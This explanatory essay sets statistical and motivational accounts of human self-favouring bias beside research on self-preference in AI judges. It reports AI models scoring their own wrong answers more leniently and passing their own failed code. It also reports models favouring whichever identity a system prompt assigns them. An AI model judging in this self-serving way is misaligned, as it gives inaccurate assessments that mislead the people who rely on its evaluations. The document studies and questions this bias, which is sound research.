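Another statistical explanation addresses why people rate themselves below average on hard tasks. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, start from the fact that people know little about their own performance and even less about other people's. When information is poor, a sensible estimate stays close to what people expected beforehand. Their estimates of others should therefore stay closer to those expectations than their estimates of themselves.

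Suppose a student expects an average score of *m* on a quiz and then learns that her own score is *x*. Her best estimate of another student's score is

β · *m* + (1 − β) · *x*, where β = *v*L / (*v*S + *v*L).

Here *v*L measures how much students differ from one another, and *v*S measures how unsure she was about the quiz's difficulty. If the two are equal, β is one half. Suppose she expected the class to average 5 out of 10, but she scored 9. She concludes that the quiz was probably easier than she expected and that she also did rather well, so she guesses that others scored 7. If the quiz was so easy that everybody scored 9, all the students make the same guess, and each believes she beat the average. If the quiz was so hard that everybody scored 1, they all guess that others scored 3, and each believes she did worse than average.

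Moore and Healy tested this on 82 students at Carnegie Mellon University, who each took 18 ten-question quizzes of varying difficulty. The students predicted their own scores and those of a randomly chosen earlier participant, and earned more for accurate predictions. On easy quizzes they scored 8.86 on average but thought they had scored 8.64. On hard ones they scored 0.71 but thought they had scored 1.50. They also placed themselves too high relative to others on easy quizzes and too low on hard ones, as the theory predicts. Overall, they did not tend to place themselves too high.

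People who underestimate their scores on easy quizzes, or wrongly believe that they did worse than others on hard ones, see themselves less favorably than their results justify. This is hard to explain if people rate themselves highly in order to feel good. Defenders of a motive can answer that hardly anyone's self-respect depends on a trivia quiz or on juggling. If so, the bias should be larger for things people care about, which researchers can check.

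Regression also helps to explain who misjudges themselves most. People with low test scores tend to overestimate their rank, while people with high scores slightly underestimate it. Justin Kruger and David Dunning argued in 1999 that people who lack a skill are also unable to notice that they lack it. But test scores also reflect luck, and the lowest scorers are disproportionately people who had bad luck. If one of them estimates her skill correctly but doesn't know she was unlucky, she will appear to overrate herself. *Estimating the Relationship between Skill and Overconfidence* confirms that such measurement error alone can create the pattern, even if skill and overconfidence are unrelated.

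On its own, regression would make low scorers overestimate about as much as high scorers underestimate, but the low scorers' errors are larger. In *Unskilled, unaware, or both?* (2002), Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller explained the difference by adding the better-than-average effect, a general habit of rating oneself above average, which raises everyone's estimates. When they statistically removed either regression or this effect, the two groups' errors became about equal. Regression therefore explains why low scorers look so deluded, but it does not explain where the better-than-average effect comes from.

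### Feelings, threats and importance

To show that a motive causes a bias, an experimenter has to change how much people want a conclusion without changing their evidence for it. Stephan and Gollwitzer tried to do this by changing what people believed about their own feelings. They hypothesized that success and failure immediately make people feel good or bad, and that this feeling prompts them to explain the result in a way that prolongs the good feeling or relieves the bad one. People who don't think the result has affected their feelings should then have less reason to explain it flatteringly.

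In their first experiment, 84 male students at the University of Texas matched abstract patterns while attached to a fake machine that supposedly measured their emotional arousal through the skin. The matching test had no right answers, and a randomly chosen recording told each man he had done either very well or rather poorly. After the men heard their results, the machine's needle climbed for some and stayed low for others. The men then rated how far ability, effort, luck and the difficulty of the task had affected their results.

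Among the men who "succeeded", those whose needle climbed gave more credit to their ability and effort, at 6.39 on a scale that ran up to 10, against 4.76 for those whose needle stayed low. Among the men who "failed", the needle made no reliable difference. (Men who saw the needle climb after a failure tended to doubt the machine. They rated its accuracy at 4.82, while those whose needle stayed low after failing gave it 7.03. Stephan and Gollwitzer took this as a sign of defensiveness in its own right.)

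The second experiment gave some participants a different explanation for their feelings. Another 68 men took a reasoning test and then swallowed a capsule of "Cavanol", which contained only baking soda. Some read that it had no side effects. Among the rest, men about to hear that they had done well read that it would make them feel pleasant and mildly excited, while men about to hear that they had done badly read that it might make them feel depressed or anxious. The men who could attribute their feelings to the pill blamed failure less on luck and the test's difficulty, and gave these factors more credit for success.

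An explanation based only on expectations does not predict this result, because taking a pill does not change a person's past record of success. The idea that people are only trying to impress the experimenter does not predict it either. *Affect as a Determinant of Egoism* (1982), a follow-up by Gollwitzer and colleagues, adds that other researchers had found the same bias in people's private opinions.

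But the evidence is weaker than the clever design suggests. The needle affected only how men rated their ability and effort, and the pill affected only how they rated luck and difficulty. Stephan and Gollwitzer attribute this to differences between the tasks, but they came up with that explanation after seeing the results. In the first experiment, the combined effect they had predicted was not significant, and they found a difference only when they analysed ability and effort separately. Each group had 13 to 20 men. The needle may also have given the men information, since a man who believes he had no emotional reaction to a result may conclude that the test was unimportant.

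Jonathon Brown, whose 1986 paper gave AI researchers the term "self-enhancement bias", tested whether the better-than-average effect depends on what people care about. In five studies published in 2012, he found a larger effect for qualities that people considered important than for unimportant ones. This difference could arise without a motive to flatter oneself, because people may work harder at what they value and so really be better at it, or at least remember more occasions when they did it well. The effect also grew after a threat to people's self-worth, which is harder to explain without such a motive, since bad news about oneself is, if anything, a reason to lower one's ratings.

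Reassurance seems to have the opposite effect. In the 1980s the psychologist Claude Steele proposed that people want to see themselves as good and capable overall, so reassurance in one part of life should make them less defensive in another. Experimenters test this "self-affirmation" by having people write about a value that is important to them but unrelated to the task, such as family or friendship. David Sherman and Heejung Kim reported in 2005 that athletes who did this after a match explained the result in a less self-serving way than other athletes. Writing about family gives athletes no information about why their team lost, so the exercise probably did not change their evidence. But it might have made them calmer or more reflective, which is a more general change than satisfying a need for self-respect.

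### Choosing a flattering definition

People rate themselves especially highly on qualities that can be defined in many ways. Behavioral Scientist's *How to Remedy “Better-than-Average” Effects* describes a family in which the grandfather thought a good driver was cautious, while the grandson values quick reactions and brakes late. Each would consider himself the better driver and would be right by his own definition.

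Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg found in *Ambiguity and Self-Evaluation* (1989) that people rated themselves in a more self-serving way when a trait could describe a wider range of behaviour. They then tested whether people's own definitions of the traits were responsible. Asking people to write down the criteria they were using did not change their self-ratings, but making them use criteria that somebody else had listed lowered them. So part of the better-than-average effect comes from people judging themselves by criteria they chose.

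People may choose a definition of a trait because it flatters them, but the definition may also have come first. The grandfather may have decided as a young man that caution mattered most and driven cautiously ever since. His high opinion of his driving would then come from an honest standard that he has tried to meet. Another result from the same paper supports an explanation that relies less on motive. When people had more possible criteria to choose from, they agreed more readily that both good and bad traits described them. People looking only for flattery would have used the extra criteria to reject the bad traits.

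Later work provides some evidence that people change their definitions of traits to suit their self-image. *Idiosyncratic trait definitions* reports that when experimenters led participants to change their self-descriptions in a self-serving direction, participants tended to do so by redefining the trait. Such a change is a much stronger reason to suspect a motive than a definition that merely happens to suit the person who holds it.

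### How a motive can work through reasoning

By 1990 there was evidence on both sides, and Kunda argued that the dispute had lasted so long partly because researchers had failed to study how a motive could affect a judgement. On her account, people who want to reach a conclusion still rely on ordinary mental processes, but the motive affects which memories they search for, which rules they apply and how hard they look for flaws. They can believe the conclusion only if they can find plausible reasons for it. For example, the father at the science fair could not vote for his daughter's poster if it were blank, however much he wanted her to win.

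If motives work through reasoning, people may reason their way to a flattering conclusion and still be motivated to reach it. To test for a motive, an experimenter has to compare people who have the same information but different wishes. Kunda describes one of her own experiments, in which people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found the article less convincing than women who drank little. Among men, heavy and light coffee drinkers found it about equally convincing, although the men who drank a lot presumably had much the same beliefs about coffee as the women who did. The women differed only when the article described the health risk as serious, so the sceptical women were the ones it threatened personally.

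A single bias can also have both kinds of cause. In *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, Pronin, Gilovich and Ross accept that the bias blind spot may help people think well of themselves, but they argue that it also arises because people experience their own view of the world as how things are. This second cause could produce the bias even in someone with no vanity.

### Five tests of a motive

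These experiments suggest five questions to ask about any self-favouring judgement. Almost any single result has an alternative explanation, so the case for a motive depends on how well several results agree.

1. Does the bias grow with threat or stakes? If the science fair's prize goes from a ribbon to a scholarship, the father should become more partial, while the physics teacher who finds familiar notation clearer should mark as before. The experimenter has to raise the stakes without also changing what the judge expects or how carefully he reads.

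2. Does it depend on feeling? If a pill, or some other distraction, gives people a different explanation for how they feel about a result, a bias that serves to manage that feeling should weaken. A negative answer would count against this particular route, but a goal could still affect judgement without any emotion.

3. Does it shrink when the need is met? Someone who has just had reason to feel good about himself should have less use for a flattering conclusion. The reassurance must have nothing to do with the thing being judged, or it will count as evidence about it.

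4. Does it exploit ambiguity? A motivated judge needs room for manoeuvre, so fixed criteria should restrain him. But ambiguity also gives more room to honest differences and to guesswork. The more telling sign is a judge who changes the criteria when a different set would favour him.

5. Does it survive statistical correction? If rational people with limited information would produce the same ratings, there is no error for a motive to explain. If an error remains, it could still come from habit, familiarity or bad reasoning, so this test can rule out a motive but cannot establish one.

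## The view that AI self-preference is a statistical artifact

On this view, most experimental results that seem to show a model favouring itself have more ordinary explanations. The model may simply have written the better answer. It may be unable to tell correct answers from incorrect ones on that question, whoever wrote them. Or it may score familiar wording highly, and its own wording is the most familiar. None of these explanations requires a model to recognise its own text or favour it for that reason. If they accounted for all the published results, a comparison with human vanity would not be needed to explain them.

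### Better answers

Good answers win votes from every judge, including the model that wrote them. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) showed how badly this can mislead a researcher. They had open models from four families, each a developer's series of related models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi), judge one another's answers to 194 prompts. No judge scored its own answers, so the experiment measured preference for answers from other models in the judge's family.

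The obvious measure of self-preference, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of the family's answers. By this measure, Qwen, whose answers were the best of the four, favoured its family by 16 points, while Yi, whose answers were the worst, showed no bias.

Keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge works better. Qwen's judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of its support, while the other judges gave the same answers 54.4%. Yi's judge gave Yi's answers 49.7%, while the others gave them 42.1%. Each family's answers received 7.6 percentage points more from its own judge, so the apparent difference between Qwen and Yi came entirely from the quality of their answers.

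Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, accounted for answer quality by using questions with checkable answers (maths problems, multiple-choice questions and short programming tasks). Eleven judge models compared their own answers with those of seven other models. When only one of the two answers was right, the researchers called a judge's vote for its own answer "legitimate" if that answer was right and "harmful" if it was wrong.

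Models that solved more problems also voted for their own answers more often, with correlations of about 0.8 on all three kinds of task. In the strongest models, most of these votes went to correct answers. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, 97% of the votes Qwen2.5-72B cast for itself in such disagreements were for a correct answer.

A high share of legitimate self-votes does not show that a model judges without bias. Imagine a model that is right in 96 of every 100 disagreements and always votes for itself without reading either answer. Its votes would be 96% legitimate, and it would count as a 96% accurate judge. Its bias would show only in the other four cases, where it would pick its own wrong answer every time. Qwen2.5-72B was not far from this. When it was wrong and the rival was right, it still voted for itself 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% of the time on MMLU, a set of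 multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge. The quality of their answers therefore explains why strong models choose themselves so often, but not what they do when they are wrong.

Researchers often use human votes as the standard for open-ended questions, but this standard has its own problem. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight models in the study.

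A flawless judge could have scored even worse. Suppose GPT-4's answer is really better in 970 of 1,000 pairs, and people pick the worse answer 10% of the time. People will prefer the rival's answer in 124 pairs, but it will really be better in only 27 of them. A flawless judge would agree with people on 22% of those 124 pairs and on almost all the others, which gives a "bias" of 0.78.

These assumptions are plausible because they imply that people prefer GPT-4 in 88% of pairs, as they did in the real data, and that two people agree 82% of the time, close to the 81% Zheng and colleagues found among experts. Real mistakes aren't random, so the calculation doesn't rule out self-preference in GPT-4. But it does show that human votes are an unreliable standard when one side nearly always wins.

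### Wrong answers

Roytburg and colleagues argue that researchers have often mistaken a model's errors for self-preference. For comparison, a pupil who thinks that 7 × 8 is 54 will write 54 and mark it as correct in anyone's exercise book. A teacher who looked only at how she marked her own work might wrongly conclude that she was favouring herself.

They begin by splitting the measured bias into parts. A judge compares its own answers with a rival's, and its "vote" is the probability that it gives to its own answer being better. Three quantities matter:

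- Acc is the share of questions on which the judge's own answer really is better.
- LSP (legitimate self-preference) is its average vote for itself on those questions.
- ILSP (illegitimate self-preference) is its average vote for itself on the remaining questions, where the rival's answer is better.

The judge's average vote for itself over all questions is Acc · LSP + (1 − Acc) · ILSP. A perfect judge's average would equal Acc. Subtracting Acc and rearranging gives

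Bias = (1 − Acc) · ILSP − Acc · (1 − LSP).

The term before the minus sign is the share of questions on which the judge votes for itself when it should not, and the term after it is the share on which the judge does not vote for itself when it should. For a judge with Acc = 0.6, ILSP = 0.5 and LSP = 0.9, the first term is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 and the second is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so the bias is 0.14. Over 100 questions, this judge deserves 60 votes and gives itself 74.

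A judge that ignored who wrote each answer and tossed a coin on every question would also have an ILSP of 0.5, so what looks like self-preference here could be random guessing. The coin-tossing judge's bias would be 0.5 − Acc. A weak model that beat its rivals 30% of the time would therefore seem to overrate itself by 20 points, and a strong one that beat them 70% of the time would seem to underrate itself by 20.

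To separate guessing from self-preference, Roytburg's team keep the question and the better answer but replace the judge's inferior answer with another model's. If several other models also did worse than the rival, the team average the judge's votes across their answers. Following their definition of self-preference, they count only the surplus, which is the judge's vote for its own inferior answer minus its vote for the substitute. If the judge in the example gives the substitutes 45% of its vote, compared with 50% for its own answers, the surplus of five points adds 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 to its bias, and the other 0.18 of its unearned credit comes from bad judging.

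Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to reproductions of four earlier studies, including those by Chen and colleagues and by Panickssery and colleagues. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained. In 44% of the experiments there was none left, or the judge favoured the other models. The average hides large differences between judges:

| Task | Judge | Vote for own inferior answer | Surplus over other models' inferior answers | Questions |
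|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (MATH500) | Qwen2.5-72B | 54.1% | 20.0 points | 20 |
| Maths (MATH500) | Llama-3.1-8B | 32.9% | −4.7 points | 129 |
| Multiple choice (MMLU) | Llama-3.3-70B | 65.4% | 23.3 points | 58 |
| Multiple choice (MMLU) | Llama-3.1-8B | 35.5% | 0.3 points | 145 |
| Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval) | Gemma-2-9B | 43.5% | 22.9 points | 324 |
| News summaries (XSUM) | GPT-4 | 47.2% | −22.8 points | 104 |

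Llama-3.1-8B gave slightly less of its vote to its own wrong maths answers than to other models' wrong answers, although its own share, a third, would look like bias without that comparison. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 20 points more than other models' wrong answers, a gap unlikely to be due to chance even though only 20 of its wrong answers were available to test. Of the 11 judges on MATH500, seven favoured their own wrong answers less than other models' wrong answers, and only two favoured their own by a statistically significant margin.

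The control can err in either direction because it requires both answers to lose to the same rival, but not to be equally bad. The substitutes for GPT-4's news summaries came from Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B, all later models. If their losing summaries were better than GPT-4's, GPT-4 was right to give them more of its vote, and the −22.8 would hide some real self-preference. The researchers checked that judges and their substitutes won about equally often overall, but this doesn't guarantee a fair match on each question.

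On maths, the control may instead remove too little of the apparent self-preference. The pupil who thinks the answer is 54 will prefer it to the correct 56, but she won't prefer a classmate's 48 to 56. Swapping her answer for the classmate's would therefore make her seem to favour her own work, although she would have accepted 54 from anyone. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the test using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were consistent with the main ones but less precise. The test can't provide much evidence about a model that had only 20 wrong answers before this restriction.

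They also offer evidence that seems weaker than they suggest. They measured each judge's uncertainty with Shannon entropy, which is highest when the vote splits evenly. Judges that were uncertain about their own inferior answers were about as uncertain about those of other models (a correlation of 0.85). They take this as a sign that self-preference plays little part. But entropy doesn't depend on which side gets the larger share. A judge that gave its own wrong answer 80% of the vote and another model's wrong answer 20% would have the same entropy in both cases.

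### Familiar wording

A model may favour its own prose even when no answer is right or wrong, and bad judging can't explain that. Wataoka and colleagues proposed that judges favour text with low perplexity, meaning text that is predictable to the model, and that they favour their own text because it tends to have low perplexity. In one of their examples, a user asked for a list of some blue items. GPT-4's answer began by noting that it could not see the objects around the user, while GPT-3.5 just gave the list. People and GPT-3.5 preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer. Such notes presumably have low perplexity for a model that often opens with them.

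To test the idea, the researchers sorted pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity and compared how often judges and people chose each answer. Most of the six open models favoured the answer with lower perplexity, and four did so more strongly than people. The researchers then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that did not. For four of the six models, the two sets gave similar results at the same difference in perplexity, so authorship seemed to add little once familiarity was accounted for. They could not test GPT-4, the model with the largest bias, because they could not obtain its perplexities.

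In a newer experiment on model families by Awuni and colleagues, text from a judge's own family had a perplexity of about 2 for that judge, and text from other families about 4. When they added this familiarity to their statistical model, the effect of family shrank by 61% but remained statistically significant. They warn against concluding that familiarity causes 61% of the bias. Something else, such as training on similar data, could make text from the judge's own family both easier for the judge to predict and more likely to be preferred. To find out, an experimenter would have to change how predictable a text is without changing its quality.

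*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) gives further reason to doubt the perplexity account. The researchers studied judging by rubric, in which the judge marks each item on a checklist yes or no. For some tasks, a program can also check the items, such as whether a reply contains no commas or whether code passes a particular test. The researchers divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed items that its own text had failed by the same rate for text from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

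They then sorted the texts into four groups by how familiar each was to the judge. In the most familiar group, the ratio was 1.48 on code, 1.03 on medical conversations and 0.94 on following instructions. If familiarity explained everything, all three should be close to 1. The result for code clearly is not, while the medical result is so close to 1 that it hardly matters in practice. (The less familiar groups contained too few of the judges' own texts to be informative.)

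This counts against the perplexity account but doesn't refute it. A quarter of all the texts is a wide band, and a judge's own text may still have been more familiar to it than the others in that band. The test also needed access to the models' probabilities, so it covered only nine open models. It left out GPT-5, which had by far the highest ratio in the study, and the original test also left out GPT-4.

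### Relatives, and models that underrate themselves

Models do not consistently favour themselves, nor do they consistently favour themselves more than they favour other models. One would expect both if self-preference came from some attachment to themselves.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had nine models answer 596 prompts and score all the answers for qualities such as helpfulness and faithfulness to the source. Three trained people also scored each answer. The researchers fitted an equation that, in simplified form, reads

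judge's score = leniency + β · (human score) + γ + λ.

Here β is how closely the judge follows the human scores, γ is a bonus that applies only to the judge's own answers, and λ is a bonus that applies only to answers by other models in its family. Leniency is included so that a tendency to score all answers highly isn't mistaken for self-preference. Suppose leniency is zero, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. If people give two answers 0.5 each, the judge will give an unrelated model's answer 0.40 and its own 0.65.

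GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave themselves a bonus. Two older Claude models gave themselves almost none, and Llama 3 8B marked itself down, especially on faithfulness, where people saw little difference between the models. The bonuses were only around 0.02 on a scale where most scores lay between 0.9 and 1, but they still mattered because the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about the same size.

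Differences in taste predict Llama's result, but a general tendency to favour oneself does not. A judge whose standards differ from people's will overrate some styles and underrate others, and its own style could be among either. In the rubric study, Llama models also came out below 1 on the medical conversations, at 0.71 and 0.80, but above 1 on code. Human raters also disagree with each other, so some of the bonuses and penalties may reflect quality that the human scores missed.

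Spiliopoulou and colleagues also found that GPT and Claude judges gave a bonus to other models in their families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Awuni and colleagues, using a more direct method, did find a bonus for Llama, but at 3.4 points it was the smallest among the four families they studied. A judge that favours unlabelled text from a related model is favouring something it didn't write. Shared training data and methods would easily explain this, since they would give related models similar phrasing and blind spots.

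In the rubric study, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B wrongly passed its own failed code about six times as often as it wrongly passed failed code by unrelated models. For failed code by GPT-5, a related model, it did so about nine times as often. Favouring itself can't explain why it was more lenient towards GPT-5 than towards itself. GPT-5's mistakes are probably harder to spot, which may explain some of the difference.

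### What the corrections leave

Critics of the artifact view can point out that some self-preference remains after every correction, much of it in strong models. If bad judging were the cause, self-preference should shrink as judges improve, but Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B had some of the largest surpluses in the matched-answer test.

GPT-5's results are the hardest for this view to explain. GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of the coding tests that its own programs had failed, against about 2% for unrelated models' programs, a ratio of 20. To check whether GPT-5's mistakes were simply harder to detect, Pombal and colleagues looked only at tests that both GPT-5 and one other strong model had failed. GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to pass its own program as the other model's, depending on the other model. On the medical conversations, the same comparison gave ratios of only 1.3 to 1.5.

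Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They paired answers that two outside models had scored within a quarter of a point of each other on a ten-point scale, and measured how often each of 20 models chose its own answer, compared with a baseline from pairs that did not include its answers. More capable models were often no less biased, and sometimes more so. The researchers use the term "Machiavellian" for judges that can recognise quality but still favour themselves, although they recorded only which answer a judge picked and did not measure intent.

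Defenders of the artifact view can reasonably reply that a strong model makes few careless slips, so a larger share of its mistakes are probably real misunderstandings, which it will repeat when it acts as judge. If GPT-5 misreads a programming problem and writes code to match, it is likely to misread the problem again and conclude that the code works. Another model may fail the same test because of a different bug that GPT-5 easily spots. Pombal and colleagues matched the failed tests but not the bugs, so their control can't rule out this explanation. A better test would put GPT-5's bug into another model's program, keeping that model's style, and check whether GPT-5 still missed it.

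The evidence is mixed on whether careful reasoning corrects such misunderstandings. Chen and colleagues found that judges cast fewer harmful votes for themselves when they wrote out their reasoning first. Roytburg and colleagues, using the matched-answer control, found no consistent benefit, and Qwen models tended to get worse. In the rubric study, increasing Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning on the instruction-following task raised its accuracy from 84% to 92%, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from about 1 to about 1.6. It had apparently become better at catching other models' failures than its own. Either a repeated misunderstanding or a bias towards its own work would produce this pattern.

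The artifact view explains experiments that hide authorship much better than those that state it, and it is weakest when only the authorship label changes. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models make selections instead of writing text, which removed familiar style as a factor. When the judges did not know who had made a selection, self-preference disappeared, and after further controls it slightly reversed. This is what the artifact view predicts. But when the experimenters labelled selections as the judge's own or as another's, the scores went up or down with the label, whether or not it was true. Quality and familiar wording cannot explain this effect, because changing the label does not change either of them.

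### Comparison with statistical accounts of human bias

Economists and psychologists have made similar arguments about people. Just as most drivers can reasonably conclude that they are better than average, a strong model can be right to prefer its own answers. The argument about wrong answers is close to Kruger and Dunning's claim that people who lack a skill also can't tell that they lack it. Showing that unskilled people overrate *themselves*, and not just bad answers in general, would require a version of the matched-answer control in which they also mark equally bad answers by strangers.

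The statistical explanations for human and AI self-favouring differ on how difficulty affects it. Moore and Healy's account of imperfect information predicts that people will place themselves too high on easy tasks and too low on hard ones. A judge that guesses appears to overrate itself most when its rivals usually beat it, and to underrate itself when it usually wins. So even if both kinds of self-favouring turned out to be largely statistical, they might not have the same cause.

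## The view that models hold a favourable image of themselves

Lehr and colleagues tested for self-preference without giving models any of their own writing to judge, so familiar wording cannot explain the results. They asked models to match names with pleasant and unpleasant words, and to rate job candidates and products connected with a named model. Across 72 experiments, about 41,000 queries and eight models, the models mostly favoured whichever identity the system prompt gave them. The researchers argue that telling a model its name extends its association between "me" and "good" to that name and to things connected with it.

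### A task borrowed from psychology

One of the researchers, the Harvard psychologist Mahzarin Banaji, helped coin the term "implicit bias", according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Mahzarin Banaji Is Probing the Black Box of LLMs*. The term covers associations that affect how people respond, though people may not report or even notice them. The usual measure is the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words as fast as they can using two keys. Words about oneself ("me", "mine") share a key with pleasant words in one round and with unpleasant words in another.

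Anthony Greenwald and Shelly Farnham used this version in 2000 to measure self-esteem. Most people respond faster when "me" shares a key with the pleasant words, which counts as a favourable implicit view of oneself. Susumu Yamaguchi and colleagues reported the same result in Japan, China and the United States in 2007, even though East Asians rate themselves less far above average when asked directly.

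In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) adapted the test for models by measuring choices instead of speed. Their prompt lists some words and asks the model to write one of two group names after each. They found many stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health in models that showed little bias on ordinary tests.

Lehr's team replaced the groups with the names of AI models. They listed eight good words, such as "love", "peace" and "success", and eight bad ones, such as "hate", "war" and "agony", in mixed order, and asked for "GPT" or "Gemini" after each. In one reply, GPT-4o wrote its own name after all eight good words and Gemini's after all eight bad ones. This was the most common kind of reply whenever a model knew its identity. The score is

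score = (good words given the model's own name + bad words given the rival's name) / words paired.

A model with no preference scores 50%. A model that wrote its own name after seven good words and one bad word would score 14/16, or 87.5%.

The Implicit Association Test requires a person to make both pairings and measures bias by the difference in speed, typically a fraction of a second. The word task records choices instead, so a model can give one name all the good words, and it often does. When Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 to choose between "white" and "black", it wrote "white" after all eight positive words and "black" after all eight negative ones, a more extreme pattern than they would expect from people. Near-perfect scores are therefore common on this task and don't show that an association is unusually strong.

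### How the preference follows the name

When tested through their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 scored between 87% and 98% against each rival. Claude sometimes wrote its own name after every word, including bad ones, and explained that it did not want to say anything negative about a competitor. The researchers had decided in advance to exclude such replies. Counting them lowers Claude's scores from 97% to 93% against GPT and from 93% to 86% against Gemini.

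The researchers then repeated the GPT-4o test through OpenAI's programming interface, which lets software query the model without the website's system prompt. The preference disappeared, with GPT-4o scoring 51% against Claude and 53% against Gemini, neither distinguishable from chance.

Yet GPT-4o's individual replies were rarely neutral. Of its 240 replies about GPT and Claude, 120 favoured GPT, 118 favoured Claude and two were tied. The scores varied almost as much as they could, so most replies must have given one name nearly all the good words. With replies split this evenly, a small nudge towards one name could make nearly all of them favour it, so a jump from 51% to 91% need not mean that the nudge was strong.

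Lehr and colleagues suspected that the absence of a line telling the model who it was explained the result. To check, they asked GPT-4o which version of Claude it was. On the website it always said that it was not Claude, but through the programming interface it usually said that it was based on Claude 2.0. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the other model in most of the later experiments, also usually said that it was Claude.

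They then added a line to the system prompt telling GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT, and the preference returned. When the line named a rival instead, GPT-4o favoured the rival. The researchers tested other models in the same way, and also invented a model called Kingo, made by an equally fictitious company called Ramp AI. The table gives each model's score for its real name over the rival's:

| Model and rival | Prompt gives real identity | Prompt gives rival's identity |
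|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Gemini | 94.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o, Claude | 91.2% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o, Kingo | 92.3% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT | 98.9% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude | 89.5% | 11.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Kingo | 91.5% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.3, Qwen | 64.3% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3, Llama | 99.1% | 31.8% |
| DeepSeek v3.2, Mistral | 95.8% | 60.6% |
| Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek | 91.3% | 39.3% |

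The false line lowered the score in every row and reversed the preference in eight of the ten. One of the two exceptions, in which Gemini was told that it was ChatGPT, fits the theory fairly well. When the test used words such as "I" and "mine" instead of good words, Gemini linked them with GPT only slightly more than with Gemini. It seems not to have fully taken on the new identity, which may explain why its preference did not reverse. When told that it was Claude, Gemini linked the "I" words with Claude almost every time and strongly preferred Claude.

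The Kingo test is the cleverest of these. A model told that it is Gemini might favour Gemini because the statement triggers favourable associations from its training data. That data can't have included anything about Kingo, so the favourable association with Kingo has to come from the statement itself.

### Companies, executives and decisions

The preference extended to companies. GPT-4o scored 98% for OpenAI over Google when told it was ChatGPT, and 10% when told it was Gemini. When told it was "Kingo", it gave Ramp AI the good words and OpenAI the bad ones every time.

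The effect carried over less well to chief executives. GPT-4o preferred Google's Sundar Pichai to OpenAI's Sam Altman under either identity, but Altman scored 38% when the model was "ChatGPT" and 9% when it was "Gemini". Gemini strongly preferred Pichai whichever identity it was given. Lehr and colleagues think that fame limited the effect, and compare this with how social status influences people. Older people, for instance, show a weaker implicit preference for their own age group than young people do for theirs.

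To test something closer to real decisions than word lists, the researchers also wrote three short cases and asked for advice on them. In one, a marketing firm was considering an applicant who thought that GPT-4 would "revolutionize life on Earth" and that Claude was overrated. In another, a software company was considering a security product that ran on one model rather than its competitor, and in the third, a hospital was considering a medical chatbot. The researchers varied which model the applicant admired or the product used, as well as the identity in the system prompt. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rated each case on four seven-point scales.

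The ratings changed only slightly with the assigned identity. As "ChatGPT", GPT-4o gave the applicant who admired GPT an average of 5.17 and the one who admired Gemini 4.98. The difference was less than a fifth of a point, yet Cohen's *d* was a fairly large 0.76, because the ratings within each group typically differed from their average by only about 0.24 points. If a panel of human managers gave the same two averages but their ratings varied by a full point, *d* would be less than 0.2. Managers would vary more because they are different people, whereas 240 replies from one model are more like one manager answering the same question 240 times. Comparing these values of *d* with those from studies of people is therefore misleading. The problem was worse in the word task. When GPT-4o was told that it was Gemini, its preference for Gemini had a *d* of 37.5, and in some versions of the task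 every reply favoured the assigned identity, so *d* could not be calculated without dividing by zero.

The effect on choices is a more useful measure. If someone drew one rating of the option connected with the model's assigned identity and one of the other option, then picked the higher, the connected option would be chosen 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% without bias. The rate was 70.6% for GPT-4o and 60.6% for Gemini.

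These averages combine results for true and false identities. With their real identities, the models favoured the connected option about 60% of the time, and the difference was significant in eight of 12 comparisons. With false identities, they favoured it about 72% of the time, and the difference was significant in all 12. When correctly told that it was Gemini, Gemini rated a Claude-powered medical chatbot as safer than a Gemini-powered one. One explanation is that both models slightly favoured their rivals to begin with, so a true identity counteracted that preference and a false one reinforced it. The experiment can't test this because it always gave the models an identity. Companies normally tell models their real identities, so 60% is the better guide to ordinary use.

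### Three controls

GPT-4o's score for GPT over Gemini was 94% when the prompt said "You are ChatGPT", but 42%, 50% and 44% under three wordings of "You are not ChatGPT". This suggests that the preference depends on the identity the model is given, and not just on the name appearing in the prompt. If the name had only primed the model, making good things about ChatGPT come out more readily, the negative statements should have produced nearly as high a score.

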